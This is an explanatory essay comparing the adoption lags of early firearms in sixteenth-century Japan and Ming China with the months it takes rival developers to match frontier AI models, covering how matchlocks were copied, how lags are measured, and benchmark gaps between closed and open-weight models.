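# How fast societies adopted early firearms, and how fast rivals match frontier AI models

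## What is being compared, and when does a lag start and end?

A technological lead is the time during which one group has a working technology and its rivals do not. Early firearms gave some armies such a lead. Soldiers in Europe and the Ottoman Empire carried shoulder guns by the later fifteenth century, and over the next few hundred years traders, soldiers and settlers took them to Japan, China, West Africa and North America. A few companies now hold a lead in artificial intelligence (AI), and rivals have usually matched their public models within months. Some writers look to the spread of guns for evidence about how quickly AI leads erode. What that evidence shows depends largely on what counts as having the technology, since a kingdom that has bought fifty muskets and a kingdom that makes fifty thousand both have guns.

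### How a matchlock works, and what making one takes

Arquebus is the general name for an early shoulder gun. The kind that Portuguese ships brought to East Asia in the sixteenth century was the matchlock, which fires by lowering a burning cord into powder when the shooter pulls the trigger. (The later flintlock strikes flint on steel and needs no cord.)

The drill for firing a matchlock is short, and a gunner can follow it without knowing how to build a gun. *Firing a Matchlock Musket*, from Japan's ministry of land, infrastructure, transport and tourism (MLIT), describes the steps. The gunner pours powder down the muzzle, drops in a ball and tamps both down with a ramrod, then puts a pinch of finer powder in a small pan beside the barrel, under a cover that keeps it dry. To shoot, the gunner clips a lit cord to a curved arm called the serpentine, opens the cover and pulls the trigger. This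 releases the arm, the cord touches the powder in the pan, and the flash sets off the main charge. Loading was slow, and the cord had to stay alight, which was difficult in rain and could reveal the gunner's position at night.

MLIT's *Lock, Stock, and Barrel* divides the work of building a gun among three crafts. A blacksmith wraps a sheet of wrought iron around a hardened rod, forges it into a seamless tube and hones the inside smooth. A woodworker cuts the stock to fit. A third specialist makes and assembles the lock, a small mechanism of spring, catch and serpentine. The tail end of the barrel is awkward to make because the smith has to close it with an iron plug strong enough to take the force of the shot. The plug screws in, so it and the barrel need matching threads. In the Japanese legend that MLIT retells, a local smith had to get this secret from the Portuguese.

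A country could have plenty of guns and still depend on foreigners for the powder to fire them. Black powder is roughly 75% saltpetre, 15% charcoal and 10% sulphur, according to *Vibroacoustic Impact on the Architectonic Heritage*, a study that used replicas of sixteenth-century guns. Saltpetre (potassium nitrate) was the hard ingredient to get. It came from soil rich in dung and urine, and the historian David Cressy, in *Saltpeter*, describes agents of the English crown digging up homes and barns to find it. England was already importing supplies in the 1510s and hired continental specialists to make saltpetre. Domestic saltpetre did not go into even half of the powder that the English army fired until about 1600, according to *Rusticall chymistry*, a history of these projects.

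### What a frontier model is, and what making one takes

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) similarly defines it as a highly capable general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most advanced ones. Because the term is relative, a model at the frontier in 2024 was well behind it by 2026, whereas a matchlock from 1550 still counted as a matchlock in 1650. Anyone who quotes an AI lag therefore has to name the model, or the level of performance, that the follower caught up with.

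A follower mainly lacks the model's weights. Such a model is a large network of simple processing units, and the weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on examples. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computer chips can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred experts, divides the production of that file into stages. Staff first collect and clean an enormous body of text and other data. The main training run then uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A further round of training, which takes a lot of skilled labour, makes the model useful for particular purposes. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

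Developers then choose how to release their models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) draws the usual distinction between closed models, whose weights are private and which outsiders can use only through an interface the developer controls, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. The weights alone do not show how the model was trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Downloading an open-weight model is like getting a musket that costs almost nothing to duplicate, without being taught how to make one.

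### Three clocks for guns

A gun lag starts at first contact, the earliest documented date on which a society encountered a given type of gun, whether in trade, as a gift or in battle. When it ends depends on the question being asked. The table gives the three end points, with dates for an invented kingdom whose ruler first saw an arquebus in 1520, when a foreign trader brought one to court.

| Clock | Stops at | In the invented kingdom | Lag |
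|---|---|---|---|
| Use lag | First recorded use of the gun by the society's own fighters | 1523: palace guards fire imported guns in a siege | 3 years |
| Copying lag | First working gun made locally | 1531: a smith in the capital makes one that fires | 11 years |
| Production lag | Local manufacture in the thousands | 1560: workshops in several towns reach that scale | 40 years |

All three figures for the kingdom are correct, so a writer can quote three years to show that guns spread fast or forty to show that they spread slowly.

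Some copying lags have no recorded end. If the kingdom had found it cheaper to keep buying firearms than to copy them, its use lag would still be three years, but a historian could say only that its copying lag was longer than the period on record. Leaving such cases out of a list of copying lags makes copying look faster than it was, because the list then includes only the societies that finished.

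First contact also has to be defined for a particular type of gun. Ming China had made its own firearms long before Portuguese ships arrived, so its lags in adopting the foreign designs start much later than China's first use of gunpowder.

### The nearest clocks for AI

The use lag is easy to identify for AI models, and it is close to zero. Paying customers can use a new closed model the day its developer opens it to the public. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in 2026, for example, Simon Willison noted on his weblog that it was already available through the company's website and its interface for programmers, with the weights to follow by 27 July.

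This sort of use is weaker than owning a gun, though. AISI points out that the developer of a closed model can control who has access and can withdraw the model altogether. A musket stayed with the buyer after it was sold. Customers of a closed model are more like people who hire a foreign gunner, who may leave.

The copying lag corresponds to the replication lag that AI researchers usually measure, which is the time from a frontier model's release to the release of another developer's model that matches it on a stated measure. In both cases the follower must produce a working example of its own. A smith could take a sample gun apart, but a customer of a closed model sees only its answers. The closest equivalent to taking the gun apart is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*,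 some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can spread abilities even from closed models, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher.

Every gun needed its own barrel, whereas a model is a file that can be copied easily, and the main constraint is the chips to run it. A developer that has matched a frontier model can therefore serve it to a large public as soon as it has enough chips. If it releases the weights, others can run the model on their own chips. The lag in copying and the lag in large-scale production, often decades apart for guns, are nearly the same for models.

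So it is fair to compare a replication lag of a few months with a society's copying lag or production lag, but not with its use lag. Comparing how soon soldiers fired imported guns with how soon a rival lab built an equal model would compare buying with making. The mistake is tempting because the use lag is often the shortest and most striking of the gun figures.

The two lags start at similar points, and neither includes the leader's whole head start. The firearms lag starts at first contact, the day the follower encountered the gun, which may be long after its invention. The replication lag starts on the day the model became public, when its developer may already have had it for some time. The research group Epoch AI observes that leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition.

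We also need a rule for when an AI lag ends. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag up to the day its weights become public, which gives Kimi K3 a lag of 95 days. That figure includes the period when anyone could already use K3 through Moonshot's own service but the weights were not yet public. This period should count if the concern is copies that nobody can recall, but not if the question is when a rival lab caught up.

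### Gap in time and gap in score

A follower's distance behind the leader can be measured in time or in score. The time gap is how many months earlier the leader reached the follower's current score. The score gap is how many points separate them today.

Suppose the leading model on some test scored 110 in April, 120 in July and 130 in October, and a rival's new model scores 110 in October. The gap in time is six months, because the leader was at 110 in April, and the gap in score is 20 points. If the leader had instead reached 150 in October, the gap in time would still be six months, but the gap in score would be 40 points. The lag in months can therefore stay the same while the difference in what the two models can do widens, provided the leader is speeding up.

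Both gaps appear in data from Raschka, who used an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. On 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a gap of 31 points. An earlier closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before. When Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. It grew by 29 days because no better open-weight model came out in that time, so a lag "at release" and a lag "as of today" are different quantities.

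Converting between a gap in time and a gap in capability requires knowing how fast the leader is improving. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months using data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. For closed models, that length was doubling every 5.5 months. A follower 4.4 months behind should therefore trail by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74. If the leader can complete a twelve-hour task, the follower should be able to complete one of about seven hours.

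A gap in capability does not convert to a fixed number of months, however. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, open-weight models trailed by an average of 8 points and four months in the first five months of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but they were released eight and a half months apart. Part of the mismatch arises because Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as level when statistical noise could account for the difference. If the open-weight model has to score strictly higher, the average lag grows to six months.

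*How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, distinguishes between lags measured looking back and lags measured looking forward. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's open-weight R1 crossed several of the same score thresholds 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. In January, one could look back and say that the best open model was 4.3 months behind the closed frontier, but nobody could have known that number in September. People usually care more about the forward-looking question of how long today's best closed model will go unmatched. That lag can't be measured until somebody matches the model, just as there is no end date for the lag of the kingdom that never made a gun.

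### Where the errors come from

For guns, the weak point is the date of first contact. Records survive unevenly, and the first recorded meeting may not have been the first. In the Ottoman case, the candidate dates for the first use of handguns run from 1394 to 1465. An error in the first-contact date shifts all three lags by the same number of years, so it distorts the shortest lag most in proportion to its length. If a shipwrecked crew had already brought arquebuses to the invented kingdom in 1510, its production lag would rise by a quarter, from 40 years to 50, but its use lag would more than quadruple, from 3 years to 13. Claims that a society took up guns almost at once therefore depend most on an accurate first-contact date.

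AI has nearly the reverse problem. Release dates are public and exact to the day, but whether one model matches another depends on the test, and the choice of test can roughly double the measured lag. *How far behind are open models* put open models 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions, and 8 to 10 months behind on benchmarks with private ones. A likely reason is that some developers tune their models towards the public tests, in which case the private figure is nearer the truth. The lag also varies by task. AISI compared the hacking skills of one open-weight model, GLM-5.2, with those of earlier closed models. It found GLM-5.2 4 months behind on short exercises and nearly 7 months behind on a long simulated attack, though it treats the second result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

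## How fast did Japan copy and mass-produce the matchlock?

Japanese smiths made a working matchlock within about two years of seeing their first one, but thousands of matchlocks appeared in Japanese armies only after about thirty years. The two-year figure comes mainly from one document. The thirty-year figure has to be inferred from battles, because counts of guns in armies are easier to find than workshop production records.

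### The first copies

On 23 September 1543, by the usual dating, a large ship arrived at Tanegashima, an island south of Kyushu. Most of what historians know about the visit comes from the *Teppoki* ("Account of Firearms"), which the Zen monk Nanpo Bunshi wrote in 1606 for the island's ruling family. *A Reconsideration of the Introduction of Firearms to Japan* (Murai 2002) translates the main passages. Two foreign traders from the ship showed the island's lord, Tokitaka, a metal tube that hit a small target every time. He bought two of these guns at a very high price, had a retainer learn to mix the gunpowder, and practised until he no longer missed.

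Tokitaka also told several blacksmiths to copy the guns. They worked for months and got the shape right, but they could not close the rear end of the barrel. The next year more foreign traders came, and Tokitaka had one of his men learn the method from a blacksmith among them. The island then produced several dozen guns "in a year or so".

Murai's translation does not mention the screw-in plug, which appears in modern retellings. One of these, from the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese philanthropic body, adds that Japanese smiths did not know how to make screws. The smith of the legend was Yaita Kinbei, who gave his daughter in marriage to one of the traders in exchange for the secret, according to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*. The *Teppoki* itself supports the plainer point that skilled smiths with a sample gun still needed someone to show them one step.

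MLIT dates Yaita's gun works to a year after the ship's arrival. If the *Teppoki*'s "year or so" began with the foreign smith's visit, the several dozen guns existed by about 1545. Copying therefore took one to two years.

### How far to trust the *Teppoki*

Nanpo wrote 63 years after the event, for patrons who wanted credit for it. Conlan (2003), reviewing a book that relied heavily on the *Teppoki*, objected that the text glorifies the Tanegashima family and that nobody had proved it drew on an older house record.

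Tsumura (2024), in *A Ship Arrived from an Unknown Country on a Fire-Bird Day*, has since found good evidence that it did. Japanese calendars numbered the days of each month and also gave every day a name from a repeating cycle of sixty. The cycle ran independently of months and years, and the lunar months varied in length, so nobody could work out the name of a past date without that year's calendar, which people did not normally keep. Nanpo wrote that the ship arrived on the 25th day of the eighth month, a "fire-bird" day. In that century, that date fell on a fire-bird day only in 1543. He also gave the correct day name for a test of the guns at a festival two weeks later. He must therefore have had a record made in 1543, or an extract from one.

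This makes the arrival and the test-firing fairly secure. It supports the copying lag less strongly, because the passage about the smiths has no day names and could come from family memory.

Some historians prefer 1542. In two Portuguese accounts, three traders reach Japan that year after a storm, and Murai moves the *Teppoki*'s story back a year to match. Murai also notes that in the *Teppoki* an islander carries a matchlock on a voyage in 1544, before the local copies would have been ready, but concedes that this man appears in no other source. Tsumura's calendar evidence is stronger, and the Portuguese accounts could still describe a different voyage. The dispute makes little difference to the copying lag, since Murai also moves the foreign smith's visit and the first copies back by a year.

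Fernão Mendes Pinto's figure for gun production on Tanegashima should not be used in any estimate. Pinto, a Portuguese merchant who turned his travels into an adventure story, claimed to have been one of the first Europeans on the island. He wrote that the islanders made 600 guns in five and a half months, or about 110 a month. Nanpo, who had every reason to flatter the island, claimed only several dozen in about a year, or perhaps three to five a month. Pinto is also a poor witness. Tsumura points out that he dated the visit to 1541 in an interview, and that he elsewhere claimed to have been in China or perhaps Burma during the years when the Portuguese reached the island. Murai thinks Pinto did visit Tanegashima fairly early and picked up some real information there, but does not believe he saw the first guns arrive.

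### Guns in battle

The first recorded gun battle in Japan took place in 1549, when the Shimazu of Satsuma, in southern Kyushu, fought the Kimotsuki, according to the Nippon Foundation. That gives a use lag of six years, which is longer than the copying lag, so smiths were making matchlocks before anyone is known to have fought with them. Gaps in the records may explain this, or a few dozen guns may have been too few to matter.

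The use lag rises to 20 years if only casualty reports count as evidence. Conlan (2010), in *Instruments of Change*, studied 94 such reports from 1467 to 1600. Warriors submitted them to claim rewards, so the reports usually recorded who was hurt and by what weapon. The earliest wound explicitly attributed to a firearm dates from the first month of 1563, when a retainer was shot in northern Kyushu.

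The speed of adoption also varied by region. The six-year figure describes the part of Japan nearest to Tanegashima. Warriors in the Kanto, the plain around modern Tokyo, took about three times as long. Murai notes that guns came into use there only in the 1560s.

Conlan's reports also show how guns fared against bows. The figures for 1600 in this table are worked out from Conlan's percentages.

| Period | Gun wounds | Arrow wounds |
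|---|---|---|
| 1560s | 88 | 64 |
| 1570s | 17 | 8 |
| 1580s | 19 | 16 |
| 1600 | about 132 | about 33 |

Conlan concludes that guns took nearly half a century to supplant bows because they were only slightly better in range and penetration. Across all the reports, arrows caused 58% of missile wounds and bullets 28%, with rocks accounting for most of the rest. Those totals overstate how well bows competed with guns, because they start 76 years before the ship reached Tanegashima. The counts by decade are a fairer test, and they show more wounds from bullets than from arrows in every decade listed.

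But the samples are small, and nearly all the reports before 1600 come from western Japan. A single clash in late 1563 accounts for 33 of the gun wounds in the 1560s and only six of the arrow wounds. Without it, the decade's count is 55 gun wounds and 58 arrow wounds. All the wounds for 1600 come from one casualty list. The data support rough parity between guns and bows about 20 years after first contact, and clear dominance for guns no later than 57 years after it.

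For much of this time, commanders were still working out how to use guns effectively. *Biting the Bullet*, a study of early firearms in Japan, finds that many warlords tried guns and then neglected them or used them badly. Until 1575, nearly all recorded fighting with guns was at defended positions.

### From dozens to thousands

According to MLIT, smiths in several parts of Japan were making guns within a decade of 1543. Tsuda Kenmotsu, from a family of warrior monks at the Negoro temple south of Osaka, took one of Tokitaka's guns home and employed swordsmiths to copy it. According to the wiki Samurai Archives' summary of the *Teppoki*, a merchant from the port of Sakai spent a year or two on Tanegashima learning to make guns. His gun works at Sakai became one of the two largest in the country. The other was at Kunitomo, a village north-east of Kyoto, where the shogun (Japan's military ruler,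 though weak by then) sent a gun with orders to copy it. At its peak, Kunitomo had more than 1,000 craftspeople.

These founding stories don't fit together well. In the *Teppoki*, Tokitaka buys two guns and keeps them as heirlooms, yet one supposedly went to Negoro and another to the shogun. Conlan avoids part of the problem by counting three imported guns. Local pride may also explain some of the early dates. Kunitomo traces its gunmaking to 1544, but the matchlock enthusiast Arthur Goetz, in *Matchlock Myths*, thinks it became important only towards 1600.

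None of this shows how many guns the workshops made, but Negoro gives some idea of the scale. It was among the first places to copy the matchlock, and thirty years later, in the 1570s, it had a force of 300 gunners.

The usual evidence for mass production is the battle of Nagashino in 1575, where Oda Nobunaga, the warlord who began the reunification of Japan, and his ally Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated the Takeda family. In the familiar version, 3,000 gunners stood behind wooden fences in three equal ranks. The ranks took turns to fire and reload, and their continuous fire destroyed the Takeda cavalry. Some historians have therefore credited Nobunaga with inventing the rotating volley about twenty years before Europeans did.

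Varley (2007), in *Oda Nobunaga, Guns, and Early Modern Warfare in Japan*, traces that version to Oze Hoan's popular and partly fictional seventeenth-century life of Nobunaga. The Japanese army's General Staff gave it official standing in a 1910 history. Hoan was reworking an earlier chronicle by Ota Gyuichi, a soldier in Nobunaga's army, which historians consider much more reliable. Ota puts the number of guns at 1,000 and does not describe rotating volleys, but he does say that gunfire cut down most of the attackers in each of five waves. Varley therefore accepts that guns won the battle, but rejects the claim that it was a turning point at which guns defeated cavalry, because most of the Takeda army probably fought on foot.

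Goetz puts the number of guns at 1,500 and attributes the figure of 3,000 to a copying error, but names no source. Ota's 1,000 is the best figure available. Estimates of the combined Oda and Tokugawa force run from about 19,000 to 38,000 men, so 1,000 gunners made up roughly 3% to 5% of it.

The Nippon Foundation gives a larger number, up to 8,000 guns, for Nobunaga's war against the fortress-temple of Ishiyama Honganji (1570–1580). Its figures need some caution because it also repeats the old story of 3,000 gunners at Nagashino. Still, several armies had substantial numbers of guns by the 1570s, and it is hard to doubt that Japan had thousands in total by then.

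The table puts these dates together. The ranges allow for first contact in either 1542 or 1543.

| Lag | Ends with | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Working guns on Tanegashima, 1544–45 | 1–2 years | 1–3 years |
| Use | Battle between the Shimazu and the Kimotsuki, 1549 | 6 years | 6–21 years |
| Production | Guns in the thousands, by about 1575 | about 30 years | 10–38 years |

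The production lag is the least certain. Its lower limit assumes that output reached the thousands as soon as several regions had workshops, which no source shows. Its upper limit is the end of the Honganji war. The guns in a battle might be years old, which would mean production reached this scale earlier than the battle suggests, or some might be imports, which would mean it did so later.

The copying lag, which is the one to set beside AI replication lags, describes a single island with a foreign smith to help.

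### Did guns arrive by other routes?

Guns had appeared in Japan before the matchlock reached Tanegashima in 1543. A visiting official from the Ryukyu Kingdom (now Okinawa) startled people in Kyoto by firing one there in 1466, and Varley cites a chronicle in which a monk gave a Chinese gun to a lord in the Kanto in 1510. Conlan finds that rocks wounded 82 men between 1524 and 1552, far more than in earlier reports, and suspects that primitive guns fired many of them. These weapons were simpler than the matchlock, so this section does not count Japan's adoption time from their arrival. Still, guns were present in Japan for 77 years before Tanegashima without, on Conlan's account, changing how armies fought.

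The lags would be more seriously wrong if matchlocks had reached Japan earlier. The surviving Tanegashima guns have a type of firing mechanism that was made in Malacca and Java and differs from those of European guns. The historian Udagawa Takehisa therefore argues that pirates brought the guns, in particular Wang Zhi, a Chinese smuggler who traded between Japan and Southeast Asia. Tsumura replies that the Portuguese had held Malacca since 1511, so they would have had guns made there to sell. Murai thinks the guns came through both the pirates and the Portuguese, who travelled on Wang Zhi's ship.

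Tsumura makes the stronger case about who sold Tokitaka his guns, but that does not rule out other arrivals. Varley thinks it likely that pirates or others had brought several kinds of guns to Japan before 1543. If a matchlock had arrived five years earlier without being recorded, the copying lag would be about seven years instead of two. If guns had arrived in more places, smiths elsewhere would also have had more than a couple to copy.

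### Smiths, buyers and imported powder

Japan already had most of the skills it needed. Swordsmiths founded many of the gun works, according to MLIT, and they knew how to forge and shape iron. The smiths on Tanegashima lacked only the knowledge of how to make one end of the barrel. Once smiths could make a complete gun, they began to alter the design, and each region developed its own style. Japanese-type guns later reached other countries, including Ming China.

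Gunmaking know-how spread mostly through people. A foreign smith taught Tokitaka's man, and the merchant from Sakai had to live on the island to learn the trade. Even in the seventeenth century, the lord of Sendai in northern Japan secretly sent craftspeople to Kunitomo to learn, because he wanted a gun works that the shogun would not know about.

Japan in the 1540s had no effective central government, and dozens of warlords were fighting for territory. Many wanted guns for these wars, but not all could get them. Varley notes that the Takeda had used guns for years before Nagashino but, like many other families, could not obtain large numbers.

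Early success with guns did not guarantee survival, either. The Negoro gunners were famous for their skill, and the temple's forces once defeated an army led by Nobunaga's brother. But in 1585 Nobunaga's successor, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, burned most of the temple down. Conlan argues that Negoro had concentrated on guns and lacked the men to hold its land. Warlords who could feed, train and supply large armies beat better-armed rivals.

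Even warlords with plenty of guns depended on foreign trade to fire them. Tokitaka's retainer learned to mix powder in 1543, but the saltpetre in it came from abroad. According to a Chinese source that Murai translates, Wang Zhi loaded a ship with saltpetre and sulphur in 1540 and traded in Japan and Siam. The Nippon Foundation says he made enormous profits bringing saltpetre to Japan from China and Siam. Goetz says the Japanese cast their own bullets from early on but regularly imported lead, and seem to have started making saltpetre only after the 1570s. He is a collector writing informally, so his dates are approximate. If they are right, Japan was still importing the main ingredient of its gunpowder when Nobunaga's gunners fought at Nagashino, thirty years after Tanegashima's smiths learned to make the gun.

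## How long did Ming China take to adopt foreign guns?

Ming China took about five years to copy one foreign gun and about fifty to copy another. The dynasty, which ruled from 1368 to 1644, adopted four foreign types: a Portuguese swivel gun, the arquebus that came by sea, the Ottoman arquebus and heavy European cannon. Each had its own first contact, so their lags have to be measured separately.

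The Chinese also already had guns, which they had invented. The early Chinese handgun was a metal barrel on the end of a wooden stick, which the gunner held out in front of him and lit by hand. Noordam (2026), in *The survival of the Chinese handgun in the late Ming, c. 1550–1644*, traces its design to the end of the Song dynasty, in the thirteenth century, and its large-scale use in battle to the early Ming. The historian Tonio Andrade reports that Ming policy set targets for hand gunners of 10% of troops by 1380 and 33% by 1466. An army that got only halfway to the 1466 target would still have had at least three times the share of gunners that Nobunaga fielded at Nagashino a century later.

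### The folangji

*Folangji* is a Chinese version of "Frank", which people across the Muslim world used for Europeans. The Chinese applied it to the Portuguese and to their swivel guns. To load a folangji, a gunner packs powder and shot into a separate metal chamber, drops it into the open back of the barrel and wedges it tight. A crew with several loaded chambers can fire several times in quick succession, though gas leaks at the joint and weakens the shot.

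According to Great Ming Military, a specialist blog, the Ming court first noticed the gun in October 1517. A translator from a Portuguese ship had given one, with a recipe for gunpowder, to an official named Gu Yingxiang. Relations then soured, and in 1521 the Portuguese fired these guns at the Ming fleet that came to drive them off the Guangdong coast.

Ptak (2003), in *The Wugongchuan (Centipede Ships) and the Portuguese*, uses Chinese records to reconstruct how Portuguese guns were copied. He Ru, a minor official who collected duties from ships, had met two Chinese men, Yang San and Dai Ming, on a Portuguese vessel. They had spent many years with the Portuguese and knew how they made ships, guns and powder. Wang Hong, a senior official in Guangdong, told He Ru to obtain these secrets. He Ru fitted out a small boat, which brought Yang (and perhaps Dai) ashore at night. The defectors made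 guns to the Portuguese pattern. In 1522 Wang Hong used the copies to defeat the Portuguese, and captured more guns in the battle.

A Portuguese letter from a prisoner in Guangzhou supports part of this story. The prisoner wrote that a Chinese Christian named Pedro told the authorities he could make gunpowder, cannon and galleys. Ptak thinks Pedro may have been one of the defectors. As on Tanegashima, the people copying the gun had help from someone who already knew how to make it.

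The copying lag and the use lag were both about five years counting from the gift of 1517, or about one year counting from the battle of 1521. Great Ming Military puts the copying itself at under 40 days, but cites no source. Noordam (2021), in *Military innovation and intrastate warfare*, writes that the Chinese took up Portuguese cannon "immediately and enthusiastically". That description fits the year after the battle better than the four years before it, when no official is known to have done anything with Gu's gun.

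Wang Hong then promoted the folangji in memorials (formal reports to the emperor). He described bronze guns, some weighing 1,000 *jin* (about 600 kg) or more, that could smash wood and stone at 350 metres, and rated them far above anything China had ever made. The court approved a proposal in a 1523 memorial to make such guns for defence. In May 1524 the commandant of Nanjing, the southern capital, asked for the method and skills that Guangdong had acquired, and the court approved that too. The Nanjing arsenal made six folangji in 1525.

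According to Great Ming Military, the Beijing arsenal started production in 1523 and nearly all of China had the gun by 1529, which would make the lag to large-scale production about 12 years. But according to a Qing encyclopedia cited by Ptak, nobody made further trials of "these weapons" between 1525 and 1534. That phrase could refer to the guns, the ships that carried them, or both. Without a count of guns, 12 years is only a rough estimate.

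Two other dates could change the lags. Ptak shows that He Ru was promoted in 1533, but Shen Defu, a later Ming writer, mistakenly gives that as the year He Ru obtained the Portuguese methods, which would make the copying lag 16 years. The second date is harder to dismiss. According to the blog, a rebellious prince, Zhu Chenhao, was secretly making folangji by May 1517, five months before the court heard of them. If so, someone in China already knew of the gun. Ptak finds the word *folangji*, used for cannon, in texts from before the clashes of 1521–22, and suggests that the Chinese may have learned of such guns from Siamese or Malays. If news of the gun had reached China in 1511, when the Portuguese took Malacca, Wang Hong's copies would have come 11 years after first contact.

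The Chinese also copied the vessel associated with these guns, a many-oared galley they called the centipede ship, but Nanjing stopped building these ships in 1534. Officials argued that existing warships could do the same job with oars added, and asked why a mighty court should imitate "inferior barbarians". The court kept using the foreign guns, so the practical argument probably mattered more than the objection to imitating foreigners.

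### The arquebus

The arquebus had a longer, thinner barrel than the Chinese handgun, which made it more powerful and accurate. It also had a stock to steady it and a lock to hold the burning cord, so a soldier could keep both hands on the gun and look along the sights.

It is unclear when the Chinese first encountered the arquebus. *The Korean snap matchlock* (Kang 2022) notes that historians of China have long debated how the gun arrived and have settled little. According to Great Ming Military, Ming forces had encountered it by 1521 and made limited numbers of poor copies from 1541. In 1548 they destroyed Shuangyu, a smugglers' island off the coast of Zhejiang, captured Portuguese gunsmiths there, and forced them to teach Chinese gunsmiths. In 1558 the central arsenal made 10,000 arquebuses.

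Whether China seems to have adopted foreign guns quickly or slowly depends on the starting date. Counting from 1548, China took at most ten years to reach production in the thousands, compared with about thirty in Japan. Counting from 1521, it took 20 years to make a first copy and up to 37 to reach production in the thousands. The 1548 capture at Shuangyu is better documented, but the earlier date is quite likely to be right. Kang shows that Portuguese forces were using matchlocks in India soon after 1509, so the crews who fought off the coast of Guangdong in 1521 probably had them too.

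The figure of 10,000 is a count of guns made, which is better evidence than anything available for Japan, but it does not measure their quality. The general Qi Jiguang wrote that a proper arquebus barrel took a month to bore. At that rate, boring 10,000 barrels a year would have taken more than 800 full-time workers. The arsenal may have had that many, or it may have rushed the work. The blog reports continuing problems with quality, and Noordam mentions a theory that many Chinese barrels were still cast bronze, not forged iron, which would explain why they overheated.

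Qi provides the best evidence of how the Chinese used the gun. In the 1550s he raised and trained a militia against the Wokou, bands of Chinese and Japanese raiders who attacked the south-east coast. His manual of 1560, the *New Treatise on Recorded Efficacy*, shows arquebusiers firing in rotating volleys, and accounts of battles in the early 1560s suggest that his men fired this way in combat. Counting from 1548 to the date of the manual, the use lag was 12 years or less.

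Qi described this drill 15 years before Nagashino, where Nobunaga's gunners supposedly invented it, but he did not invent it either. According to Noordam, Ming handgunners had fired volleys in various forms since at least the late fourteenth century, and Chinese crossbowmen had used rotating ranks long before that. The Chinese therefore already had a way to fight with the new guns when they began learning to use them.

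### Japanese or Portuguese models?

In the early 1570s Qi wrote that China had no arquebuses until it got them from the Japanese. The story of the captured gunsmiths suggests that the guns came from the Portuguese instead.

The guns themselves do not easily show whether China copied Portuguese or Japanese arquebuses. Kang traces the snap matchlock from Bohemia to Portugal and then to Goa, the Portuguese base in India, where smiths combined its German lock with barrels forged in a Turkish style. This hybrid spread to Southeast and East Asia, so the Portuguese and Japanese guns of the 1540s belonged to the same family, and a Chinese copy of either would have looked much the same. Comparing early Chinese arquebuses with Japanese guns of the 1590s is also unreliable, because Japanese smiths had had almost fifty years to change the design.

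The first models more likely came from the Portuguese, because Japanese smiths had only just begun making matchlocks and can hardly have supplied many of the guns at Shuangyu in 1548. They could have supplied them ten years later. Zhao Shizhen, a firearms expert of the 1590s, recorded his grandfather's memory that the "Japanese pirates" had no muskets when they first raided Zhejiang and acquired them six or seven years later. Qi, who fought these raiders in the 1550s, may simply have been describing the guns he captured.

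The answer makes little difference to China's lags, but it affects which country counts as the leader. If the model was Japanese, China was copying from a country that had only just caught up itself.

### Why the old handgun survived

Arquebusiers remained a minority in the Ming army even after China made 10,000 arquebuses. In the late 1560s Qi moved to the northern frontier, where he commanded about 100,000 troops against the Mongols. He planned for gunners to make up 40% of his infantry combat units, and for half of the gunners to carry arquebuses. Even under this plan, by the arquebus's leading advocate, only a fifth of the troops in these units would have carried one more than twenty years after Shuangyu.

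Qi blamed the soldiers, whom he called stupid and impatient. They didn't hold the gun to their cheek, ignored the sights, and lit the powder by hand even though the gun had a lock to do it. Noordam thinks they learned these habits on the old handgun, which sometimes exploded and was dangerous to hold near the face. Qi also had limited authority. His officers preferred bows, and many of the best troops were personal retainers who answered to their own commanders.

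Other officers thought the arquebus was the wrong gun for the north. Wang Minghe, who had served on several frontiers, wrote in about 1599 that the steppe wind blew away the priming powder and that cold hands made loading difficult. After three quick shots, the barrel needed cooling with a damp cloth. Once the Mongols got close, the gun was no use as a club. He preferred the "three-eyed gun", a handgun with three barrels that could fire quickly and then serve as a club or spear. The reward system also discouraged soldiers from using the arquebus. They claimed rewards with the heads of enemies they had killed, and a gunner who killed at long range could not leave the formation to collect the heads.

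Historians disagree about whether the Ming were right to keep the handgun alongside the arquebus. Kenneth Chase accepts that a high rate of fire made sense against cavalry but still considers the handgun an inferior choice. Noordam thinks the Ming were right to keep both weapons, because each did things the other could not. Wang's complaints are specific and practical, which supports Noordam. But most of the evidence comes from manuals, whose writers were arguing for what armies ought to do. Qi, who had fought on both fronts, rated the arquebus above the handgun in range, accuracy and penetration, and by 1584 he thought well-trained arquebusiers could replace archers in the south. The use lag of 12 years or less applies to the south-east coast, and in the north the change was still incomplete when the dynasty fell.

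### The Ottoman arquebus

The type of arquebus that had come by sea was a snap matchlock, in which the trigger released a spring that drove the burning cord into the powder at once. On the Ottoman gun, squeezing the trigger lowered the cord gradually, and releasing it raised the cord again.

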